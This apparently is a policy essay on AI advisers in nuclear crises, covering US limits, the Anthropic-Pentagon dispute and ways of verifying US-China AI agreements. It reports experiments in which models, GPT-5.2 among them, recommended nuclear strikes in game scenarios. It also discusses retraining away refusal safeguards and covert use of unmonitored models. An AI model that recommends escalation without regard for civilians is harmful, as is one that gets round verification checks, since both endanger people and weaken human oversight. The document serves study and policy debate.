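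Models may be no more careful as advisers than as leaders. In an experiment reported in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country with one move left in a fictional contest and a chance to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. The models were told that the country's leaders expected to win, and their instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 chose to launch in every English-language run, even when its side was already far ahead.

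GPT-5.2 was an adviser in both experiments, so its role can't explain the difference, but the task probably can. Touchent designed the contest so that a launch guaranteed victory at no risk, and presented it as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. No real crisis is like that, but an officer who asks a model how to win, without saying that the president also wants to avoid a war, may get more aggressive advice than the president would want. The source check would not catch this problem, which comes from the officer's question.

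The language a model reasons in also matters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far ahead, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese, though the rest of the prompt was the same English text. Touchent did not test Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues used only English. Tests in English may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a Chinese staff would get from the same model.

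The country a model advises also affects its answers. On average, the models in the nuclear benchmark chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect real differences in strategy. An American staff might ask a model to predict North Korea's next move by answering as if it advised Pyongyang. We can't determine from the benchmark whether the prediction would be a valuable warning or an exaggeration that adds to the fear Schelling described.

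A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who saw one answer would not know that the next run might have contradicted it. Staff can easily fix this by running the question five times at once and reporting all the answers. Agreement among the answers would not prove the advice safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

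### How AI advice could make crises safer

Horowitz points out that tired, angry or poorly trained people make errors in war that software might prevent, and that faster detection of a launch could give a leader more time to think. He also finds some predictions of disaster hard to reconcile with how militaries behave. Officers want their systems to work, and leaders want to control whether a conflict escalates. A government that cares about reliability or control has little reason to rush an unreliable system into nuclear command.

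Better information could also reduce fear between rivals. CSIS argues that AI that reduces uncertainty is likely to support deterrence. Schelling's multiplier also magnifies reductions in risk. If better warning cuts a from 5% to 2.5% for both governments, the chance that each attacks falls from 10% to 5%. If leaders with better information also react less strongly to each sign of danger, and k falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance falls to about 3%.

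AI advice may also provide better options. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions and let the models reject every listed option and propose something else. The models made 40 proposals, many of which combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Most were close to the model's usual choice. Of the 12 that were not, eight moved toward restraint or cooperation and four toward force. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking a model to write options may be more useful than asking it to pick one. Staff should probably ask for concessions explicitly, because the models in Payne's games never chose any.

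Better warning software could reduce false alarms but make officers more likely to believe those that remain. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that was not happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Better software might not have raised the alarm, but if it had, an officer who had learned to trust it might have reported a real attack. If new software cut false alarms from 50 a decade to five but made officers ten times as likely to believe each one, they would believe as many false alarms as before.

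Horowitz adds that developers have very few examples of a nuclear attack to learn from, so they have to train warning software on simulated ones. An enemy might also try to hack or deceive the software. These problems make it important to keep a trained person and independent sensors between an AI warning and a president.

### When each side may be right

Horowitz thinks both views could be right at different stages in the life of a technology. At first, people expect too much of it and miss its errors. After disappointments, they trust it too little, even as it improves, and may ignore a helpful warning or correction. With more experience, their trust comes to match what it can do. He expects the danger to be greatest in the first stage and least in the last.

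The idea helps explain why experiments on trust disagree. The West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and the Israeli personnel tended to reject advice, so different users of the same kind of system may be at different stages. A new model can also undo what people have learned if it is better at most tasks but more often answers when it lacks the information to do so reliably. Horowitz presents his stages as a theory and says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the debate.

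He also expects governments to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. That confidence depends partly on how easily rivals can find those forces. AI can combine drone and satellite images to track mobile missile launchers, and sensors at sea may help locate submarines. The side that can find its rival's weapons may feel safer, but the rival may feel pressure to launch before losing them.

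Horowitz doubts that such tracking will soon make a first strike practical, because the attacker has to find the launchers, pass on their positions and hit them before they move. Even with a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, an attacker would have only a 0.6% chance of destroying them all, assuming the chances are independent. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each one. But the rival can't observe these percentages, and may put its forces on a more dangerous footing because it fears a first strike would succeed.

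AI Frontiers argues instead that people remain the likely cause of a nuclear war. It argues that political leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives or blindly follow a machine against their own judgment, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. But the essay also warns that AI is making war more likely by feeding an arms race, adding to misperception and speeding up weapons. Governments can't measure the quality of a rival's AI the way a navy can count battleships, so they may imagine a gap that does not exist, as Americans did with Soviet bombers and missiles in the Cold War.

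The argument is convincing about handing over launch decisions but less convincing about advice, because leaders can be influenced without deferring to anyone. A president with great confidence in his own judgment may be especially pleased by an AI assessment that agrees with it, which is the danger Yarhi-Milo described. Even though he would make the decision himself, he might make it because of what the AI wrote.

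### Uses that add risk and uses that reduce it

AI advice is most likely to make a crisis safer when it helps people question what they believe. It can connect reports that analysts have overlooked, look for an innocent explanation of an alarming event, or find weaknesses in a plan that everyone favors. Mistakes in this work still matter, but people have a chance to catch them before anyone acts. Banning these uses could increase the risk of war, for instance by leaving a false warning unexplained.

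The risk is greater when staff ask a model whether to escalate, particularly if they mention only winning or set a deadline. It is also greater when leaders treat a forecast of a rival's restraint as fact, or when an AI warning triggers a prepared order without time for a person to judge it. Using AI to track a rival's nuclear forces is harder to judge, because the information may be accurate and useful to the side that has it and still make both sides less safe.

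In a nuclear crisis, bad advice and delay could each lead to war, so whether a limit on AI advice is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to prevent a war compared with how likely it is to cause one. If a president has several days to decide whether to threaten a nuclear strike, a rule could require five runs of the same question, a second version that states the aim of avoiding war, and an option written by people who have not seen the AI's answer. That might take an hour or two. The chance that this delay would cause a war is close to zero, so the rule would be worthwhile even if it seldom changed the decision. If the president had only six minutes before impact, the same rule could use up all of that time.

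## Whether one country's limits last without reciprocity

A rule that makes staff question an AI's advice can prevent a war only if it is still in force when the crisis comes. Opponents of limits doubt that it would be, because they expect a government to drop its own limits once it sees that its rivals have not adopted any. The US record is short, but some limits have lasted while others ended quickly.

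Let g be the yearly gain that officials expect from dropping a limit, T the number of years they expect to enjoy it, and R what the repeal would cost them in time, votes and political support. They will want to repeal the limit when

gT > R.

Suppose T is four years, and that officials lose 1 unit by rescinding a presidential memorandum and 20 by repealing a statute. If they think they lose 1 unit a year under a limit, they gain 4 by dropping it, so they would rescind a memorandum but leave a statute alone. If they think they lose 6 a year, they gain 24 and would try to repeal even a statute. If they think they lose nothing, the limit can last in either form.

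A rival's behavior affects g, the estimated yearly cost of the limits. If China's use of AI raises the American estimate of g from 1 to 3, the gain from repeal, gT, rises from 4 to 12, which still isn't enough to make repealing the statute worthwhile. Opponents who say unilateral limits cannot last are in effect claiming that a rival's freedom from such limits always raises gT above R.

### National Security Memorandum 25

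President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. In it, the White House (2024) called for wider use of AI along with protection for civil liberties, privacy and safety. The detailed rules were in a framework released with it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework sorted the uses it regulated into prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses affecting federal personnel.

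Under the framework, agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The White House also prohibited removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That ban and the requirement to label intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs with a warning applied most directly to AI advice.

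A use was high-impact if an AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, including to national security. Before such a use, an agency had to weigh the benefits and risks, test the system in a realistic setting and train its operators. Where practicable, it also had to have the system evaluated by reviewers who had not helped develop it. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. An AI tool that recommended military options in a strategic crisis would probably have qualified as high-impact, although the framework's examples did not include one.

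Agencies had 180 days, until about April 2025, to start following these practices. On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in a single sentence of NSPM-11. The practices had been mandatory for about 13 months, all during his presidency. He did not need a vote in Congress, and under its own terms, the framework gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

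The repeal fits the opponents' prediction in one respect, because the White House complained in NSPM-11 that competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight. The repeal did not remove every safeguard, though. The White House ordered agencies in the memorandum to develop standard methods for testing AI and a training curriculum that covers its limitations. But the memorandum has no list of prohibited uses like the framework's, no requirement for warnings on intelligence produced only by AI, and no instruction to guard against automation bias. The civil-liberties group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

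The White House probably kept testing and training because they help the armed forces get tools that work. Both take time, so if Chinese competition made the delay from any safeguard unacceptable, we would expect the White House to have dropped them too. This is only an inference from two documents, and officials could still restore other safeguards in the policies that NSPM-11 requires them to write.

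### The guidance that was due by October

NSPM-11 set most of its deadlines at 90 or 120 days. Within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, officials were to issue a policy for governing AI in national-security systems, a classified annex and an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. Within 120 days, by October 3, they were to produce new purchasing procedures, the training curriculum, the testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks.

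Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this they finished. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced an updated directive, but it may have completed one without publicity. The White House asked for the testing methods to be published only "where appropriate", and the annex is secret.

The governance policy matters most for AI advice, because it could bring back warnings or bans. The White House wanted it to match the rules for other government AI as far as appropriate. NSPM-11 does not name the 2025 intelligence directive that requires agencies to disclose AI's role in what they produce, but that requirement may change because agencies must revise all relevant policies to fit the memorandum.

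Directive 3000.09 has lasted better. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and administrations of both parties have kept it even though China has no matching rule. It covers weapons but not advice, and it regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, which makes it easier for commanders to accept. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. An update could make the directive clearer or weaker, and NSPM-11 allows either.

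### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's objection

Anthropic's restrictions came from a supplier rather than the government, but they raise a similar question because other suppliers were willing to do without them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not technically enforce these terms or see what the military asked the model. With the restrictions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

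In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

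At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told all agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the designation.

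Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behavior during an operation, that its terms went beyond what the law required, and that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He also objected that the company's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. Michael later said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its restrictions. If so, his concern about delay was reasonable for decisions like missile defense, where the crew may have only seconds.

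Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular operation. Before the designation, he told the Pentagon that the company had not objected to the operation in question.

By the Pentagon's account, the two restrictions would not have blocked anything it planned to do. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The Pentagon objected to letting a company set such limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it depends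 on reserves control over lawful uses.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and had misused the older law, which concerns sabotage by adversaries. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But she wrote that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts.

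On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which dates from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

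The two courts also disagreed about future models. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old ones. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and that the government hadn't explained why this testing would miss a harmful change. The disagreement matters beyond this case because a military that depends on frequent new models depends on their developers, even if nobody can tamper with the version already in use.

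On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. For now, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defense work.

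NSPM-11 extended the Pentagon's position to other suppliers while the lawsuits were under way. Under the memorandum's policy, no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. An agency may grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report it to the White House within 30 days. One restrictive term may not amount to a repeated pattern, but a supplier that insists on such terms now risks losing its contracts.

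A lack of reciprocity among AI companies, rather than countries, weakened Anthropic's position. Other companies would accept the Pentagon's terms, so Hegseth could threaten to replace Claude. None of Michael's reasons, as the California court describes them, concerned what China was doing. The restrictions apparently did little to slow the military, but they failed because officials thought they reduced its authority. The formula's g therefore has to include loss of authority.

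### Human control over nuclear weapons

The American policy of keeping humans in control of nuclear use has lasted longer. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contained the commitment, and Biden's framework repeated it in 2024. The policy stood for about two years without Chinese agreement, until President Xi endorsed human control over nuclear use in late 2024. Its survival since then is weaker evidence that unilateral limits last, because there has been some reciprocity.

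Congress put part of the policy into law in December 2024. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a provision of the annual defense bill, says that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Congress wrote "should" rather than "shall" and attached no penalty, spending restriction or reporting duty. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, therefore goes too far in saying that Section 1638 ensures human control over the final authorization.

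The provision also covers less than the framework did, because it refers only to executing the president's decisions, while the framework also protected the human role in informing them. An AI system could write the whole briefing on which a president bases a launch order without violating Section 1638, as long as people carried out the order. When President Trump rescinded the framework, the human role in informing nuclear decisions therefore lost its clearest protection. The HALO Act would restore that protection, since the bill uses the framework's phrase about informing and executing decisions.

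Human control over launch probably lasts because it has so few drawbacks for the people in charge. Presidents want to make this decision themselves, and officers want weapons that fire only on a valid order. AI can still help with early warning and planning, and Congress praised both uses in the same section. The drawbacks would grow if warning times became too short for a president to respond, which was Lowther and McGiffin's reason for proposing an automated response. Even then, the United States could choose forces that would survive an attack, as their critics suggested.

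### How hard each kind of limit is to undo

The legal form of a limit determines who can remove it and who can object if officials ignore it.

| Form | Who can undo it | Main obstacle | Who can enforce it | US example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum | The president alone | Almost none in law | Officials inside the government | Memorandum 25, rescinded after 19 months |
| Supplier's contract | The two parties, or the government by ending the contract | The cost of finding a replacement | Courts, though the supplier may never learn of a violation | Anthropic's two restrictions |
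| Department directive | The defense secretary, or the president by order | Internal review | Officials inside the department | Directive 3000.09, in force since 2012 |
| Statute that states a policy | Congress | Votes in both chambers, plus the president's signature or a two-thirds override | Mainly Congress, through hearings and budgets | Section 1638 |
| Statute that imposes a duty | Congress | The same | Congress, and sometimes courts | Some of the pending bills |

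In January 2026, Hegseth let his Barrier Removal Board waive any requirement that did not come from a statute, which made non-statutory limits even easier to remove. An official who wants to protect a safeguard from the board therefore needs Congress to enact it.

Courts may do little to enforce even a statute in wartime. In March, Anthropic asked the Washington appeals court to suspend the designation during the case, and in April the judges refused. They were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges would probably be at least as reluctant to decide whether the CIA had checked the sources of a president's briefing, and few people outside the government would know enough to sue. Compliance with a law requiring that check would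 depend mostly on officials' habit of obeying the law and on Congress's control of their budgets.

### Bills in Congress

The annual defense bill is the most likely route for a new statute, since Congress passes one nearly every year and used it for Section 1638. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that, by mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version for 2027. Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision meant to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also reported the Senate committee's support for rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

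In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress to include strong rules in the final bill. But a rule about who authorizes lethal force does little to restrict AI advice, and Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act does equally little to restrict such advice on nuclear weapons. So the HALO Act comes closest to regulating what reaches the president.

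Repealing a statute takes votes in Congress that are hard to get, and so does passing one. Any provision has to survive negotiations between the two chambers and then go to a president who has told agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to AI. Lawmakers may find it easier to agree on weak language like that of Section 1638, which would last but restrict very little.

### Whether unilateral limits have to fail

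Directive 3000.09 has lasted for years, and the nuclear policy was still in place when China endorsed it, which suggests that unilateral limits can last. The US cases better fit the narrower claim that limits fail when they seem burdensome to the people who can remove them or are easy for those people to remove. Memorandum 25 seemed burdensome to a new administration and took one signature to rescind. Anthropic's terms seemed to threaten military authority, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

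This explanation also has weaknesses. It is easy to call a limit burdensome after it has failed, so a fair test would estimate the burden beforehand. There are also only a few cases, and none is a burdensome limit that Congress imposed as a binding duty, so we can't tell from them whether legal force can protect a rule that officials badly want to drop. And the limits that lasted may have done so because they barely affected AI advice, in which case they give little reason to expect that stricter limits on it would last.

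Opponents can also point out that their prediction has not faced its hardest test, since no rival has yet beaten the United States in a crisis through better AI advice. If one did, American officials might raise their estimate of g overnight, and Congress might repeal a statute within weeks. A limit that has little downside only while rivals' tools are unproven could then disappear when leaders most needed it.

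The source check has a reasonable chance of lasting if lawmakers limit the time it takes. They could exempt decisions that must be made before a check could be completed, and require staff to verify only the decisive claims when time is short. They would also do better to place the duty on the agencies that write assessments than on the president, who would resent a rule about what he may read and might challenge it as an intrusion on his powers as commander in chief. Agencies could report to Congress each year how long the checks took and how many errors they caught, which would help a later administration decide whether to keep the rule.

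## Whether limits inside a rival government can be verified

A strict limit, such as a ban on AI advice in strategic crises, is risky for the United States unless China adopts it too. In the earlier example, the United States needed to be two-thirds confident that China would. Verification, or gathering evidence of whether another state is keeping a commitment, could provide some of that confidence. But it requires a commitment to verify, and Washington's and Beijing's statements so far concern human control, not AI advice.

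### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before. China's official summary made the same point about human control, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024).

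Both governments put the nuclear commitment in writing only in their own accounts of a meeting. They signed nothing and did not say how either could check on the other. A year later, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) still urged the two leaders to have officials work out implementation and verification. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons, yet have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

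In the next written agreement, reached when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments published this, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. None of this restricts what either country may do with AI, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the agreement includes no enforcement or verification.

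The main public evidence for the broadest understanding is a television interview. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as Lawder and Chiacu report. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should guard against its safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence doesn't mention military decisions and presents the idea as Xi's proposal. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*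 (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

These promises do not restrict AI advice, so even if both governments keep all of them, a human can still base the final decision on an unchecked AI assessment. Bessent's wording is also unclear about which decisions it covers. A ship that automatically fires at an incoming missile might violate a rule about "any military decisions" but not one about "major military actions". If a Chinese ship did this, American officials could not say whether China had broken its promise.

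Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same term to justify different levels of autonomy (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Without a shared definition, better monitoring would not help much, because inspectors would not know what to look for.

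### What outsiders could observe

Outsiders can observe very little when a government uses AI for advice. An officer types a question, possibly on an ordinary computer, and gets an answer a minute later. The same model may be used for the rest of the day to translate documents, a use no one has proposed to ban. Missile silos and large training runs are easier to detect. A new silo takes months to build, and satellites can photograph the work. A large training run occupies thousands of AI chips for months, usually in buildings that draw a lot of electricity.

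A staff's use of AI in a crisis would leave a far smaller trace than a training run. A training run that uses 5,000 chips for 90 days takes 450,000 chip-days. A PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s in 2025, and a staff that used that many chips throughout a week-long crisis would use 112 chip-days, or about 0.025% as much. If inspectors could account for 99% of the chip-days in the training run, the missing 1% would be enough for about 40 such crises.

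The time it takes to break a rule also matters. A country that gives up a type of missile needs months or years to rebuild it, so its rival has some warning. But a government's staff could obey a ban on AI advice for ten years and break it in the first hour of a crisis, so clean inspections in peacetime would be weak evidence that the ban would hold when it matters most.

But if American officials discovered that China was using AI advice in a crisis, they could start using it too within minutes, provided they had kept the tools ready and the staff trained. The United States would have gone without AI advice for hours or days, which would do limited harm in a crisis lasting weeks. This makes an unverified limit on advice less dangerous than an unverified limit on missiles. However, being able to respond quickly helps little if the violation stays secret until the crisis is over.

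Even an inspector in the room might not be able to verify human control, because the inspector could see an officer click a button but not whether the officer had considered refusing. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange among American and Chinese specialists, Sun Chenghao argues that human control must be "demonstrable", not just asserted. Sun notes that in many systems the human nominally in charge only gives formal approval.

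### When proof exposes too much

A government could offer better evidence by letting its rival watch more closely, but that is dangerous. In their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs monitoring that makes a state's weapons visible enough to prove compliance, but not so visible that the state becomes easier to attack. Often no level of monitoring does both. They found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arming between the world wars and in the Cold War.

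An agreement is possible only if each country can safely allow enough monitoring to convince the other. Missile silos can require little monitoring, because a photograph from space shows the silo without revealing how to defeat the missile. Limits on AI advice require much more, and governments can safely allow only a little, because the evidence lies inside secret deliberations.

For example, to prove that American analysts perform the source check by opening every report an assessment cites, Washington would have to show Beijing the reports, which would expose its spies and intercepted calls. It could instead hand over a redacted log, but anyone can fake a log. Disclosing enough to convince Chinese officials would do far more damage than the check could prevent.

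In their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Agreements are hardest when the uses look alike, so that inspectors have to get closer to detect a violation, and the technology is so widespread that getting closer exposes many other secrets.

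Colin Kahl, an American participant in the exchange that Sisson began, thinks AI has this problem in two ways. Software with military uses runs on both civilian and military networks, and it is extremely hard to tell which military drones or satellites contain AI. AI advice adds another difficulty, because a permitted use and a forbidden one can differ only in the question asked. "Summarize this report" and "Should we bomb the missile sites?" could go to the same model on the same machine.

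Perry World House thinks people overstate some of the obstacles to agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not become outdated as quickly as the models do. Private companies develop much of the technology, so some standards and testing practices are already public, which makes them easier to refer to in an agreement than a classified program. This is a good reason to expect agreement on how to test a model, but it doesn't help anyone find out which models Chinese generals consult.

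### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Researchers have designed ways to verify AI agreements while exposing less, but mostly for agreements about developing powerful models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and each country's own intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of AI chips for multiple months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones, so it doesn't cover AI advice.

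In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose locating the chips first. Inspectors would count them and install cameras, or the chips would transmit their location. Each data center would then log its chips' work, and inspectors would confirm that the hours left over were too few for a forbidden training run. This approach works only if the forbidden activity needs many chip-hours.

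One promising verification proposal would restrict large-scale AI training but deliberately leave AI advice possible. Training a large model across many groups of chips requires the groups to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a question in text requires very little. Inspectors could therefore restrict the flow of data into and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could no longer join a large training run efficiently, but they could still run a model that writes war plans.

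Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers, because inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest keeping a model's weights inside a guarded data center and watching that center closely. This could work for a model whose weights are kept secret, but it can't work for the many Chinese models that anyone can download, including the DeepSeek and Qwen models that the PLA has sought.

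Secure evaluation is more relevant to advice. Some chips can run a program in a sealed environment that lets both sides approve the code without either seeing the other's secrets. A government might use this to show that its AI crisis adviser had passed an agreed test, such as not recommending a nuclear strike when a concession was available, and that its command center was running the same model. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a major state and that evaluation science is still immature. The method would also not show whether officials were using a second model on a separate laptop.

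Another proposal is to build models that refuse to violate international agreements. The restriction would then apply wherever the model was used, including in meetings that no inspector could attend. But someone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove the restriction, and staff could switch to a model that never had it.

Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for features inside chips, because one side would have to trust a chip that the other might have influenced. China is developing its own chips and, according to AsiaOne, argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Beijing would probably distrust any scheme that depended on American chips.

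People may be the best source of evidence about advice, because an analyst knows whether an assessment came from a model even when no sensor can detect it. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. But how well these methods work depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of revealing it, a secret training project with 1,000 staff will almost certainly be exposed, while a crisis team of 20 has only an 18% chance of being exposed. Neither president is likely to let foreign officials interview that team.

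The table sets out what each mechanism could show.

| Mechanism | Training or large-scale deployment | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Whether a country has undeclared capacity for a large run | Almost nothing, because a few chips are enough |
| Security features in chips | What models and code the declared chips ran | Which model a declared machine ran, if a government allowed this in a command center |
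| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Little, unless a government allowed them in a command center |
| Power sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for the power used | Nothing reliable, because advice uses so little |
| Limits on data flow | That the chips can't efficiently join a large run | Nothing, because the chips can still answer questions |
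| Secure evaluation | That a declared model passed an agreed test | That an approved model passed, but not that staff use no other |
| Models that refuse forbidden tasks | That the declared model won't help with a violation | The same, until someone retrains or replaces it |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects, with many possible witnesses | Direct evidence, but from very few witnesses |
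| National intelligence | Hidden data centers and projects | Direct evidence, though revealing it may expose the source |

### Hotlines, declared procedures and expert talks

Because compliance is so hard to prove, governments may have to settle for reducing mistrust through confidence-building measures such as exchanges, notices or contact channels. Lonergan thinks the September agreement is best understood as one of these measures. In the CSIS exercises, players who knew less about how their rival used AI eventually chose stronger conventional attacks, so telling a rival more could prevent some escalation in a crisis, even if the rival can't confirm all of it.

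The easiest measure is for each government to describe its own procedures. Kahl suggests that the United States and China exchange their principles for testing military AI and document the process without sharing code. China could ask whether American analysts must check an AI assessment before it reaches the president, and the United States could ask the same about Chinese staffs. Either government might lie, but the American answer would be easier to check because journalists, courts and congressional hearings regularly reveal what US agencies do. China therefore has better evidence about American limits than the United States has about Chinese ones, so American officials could reasonably ask China to disclose more in return.

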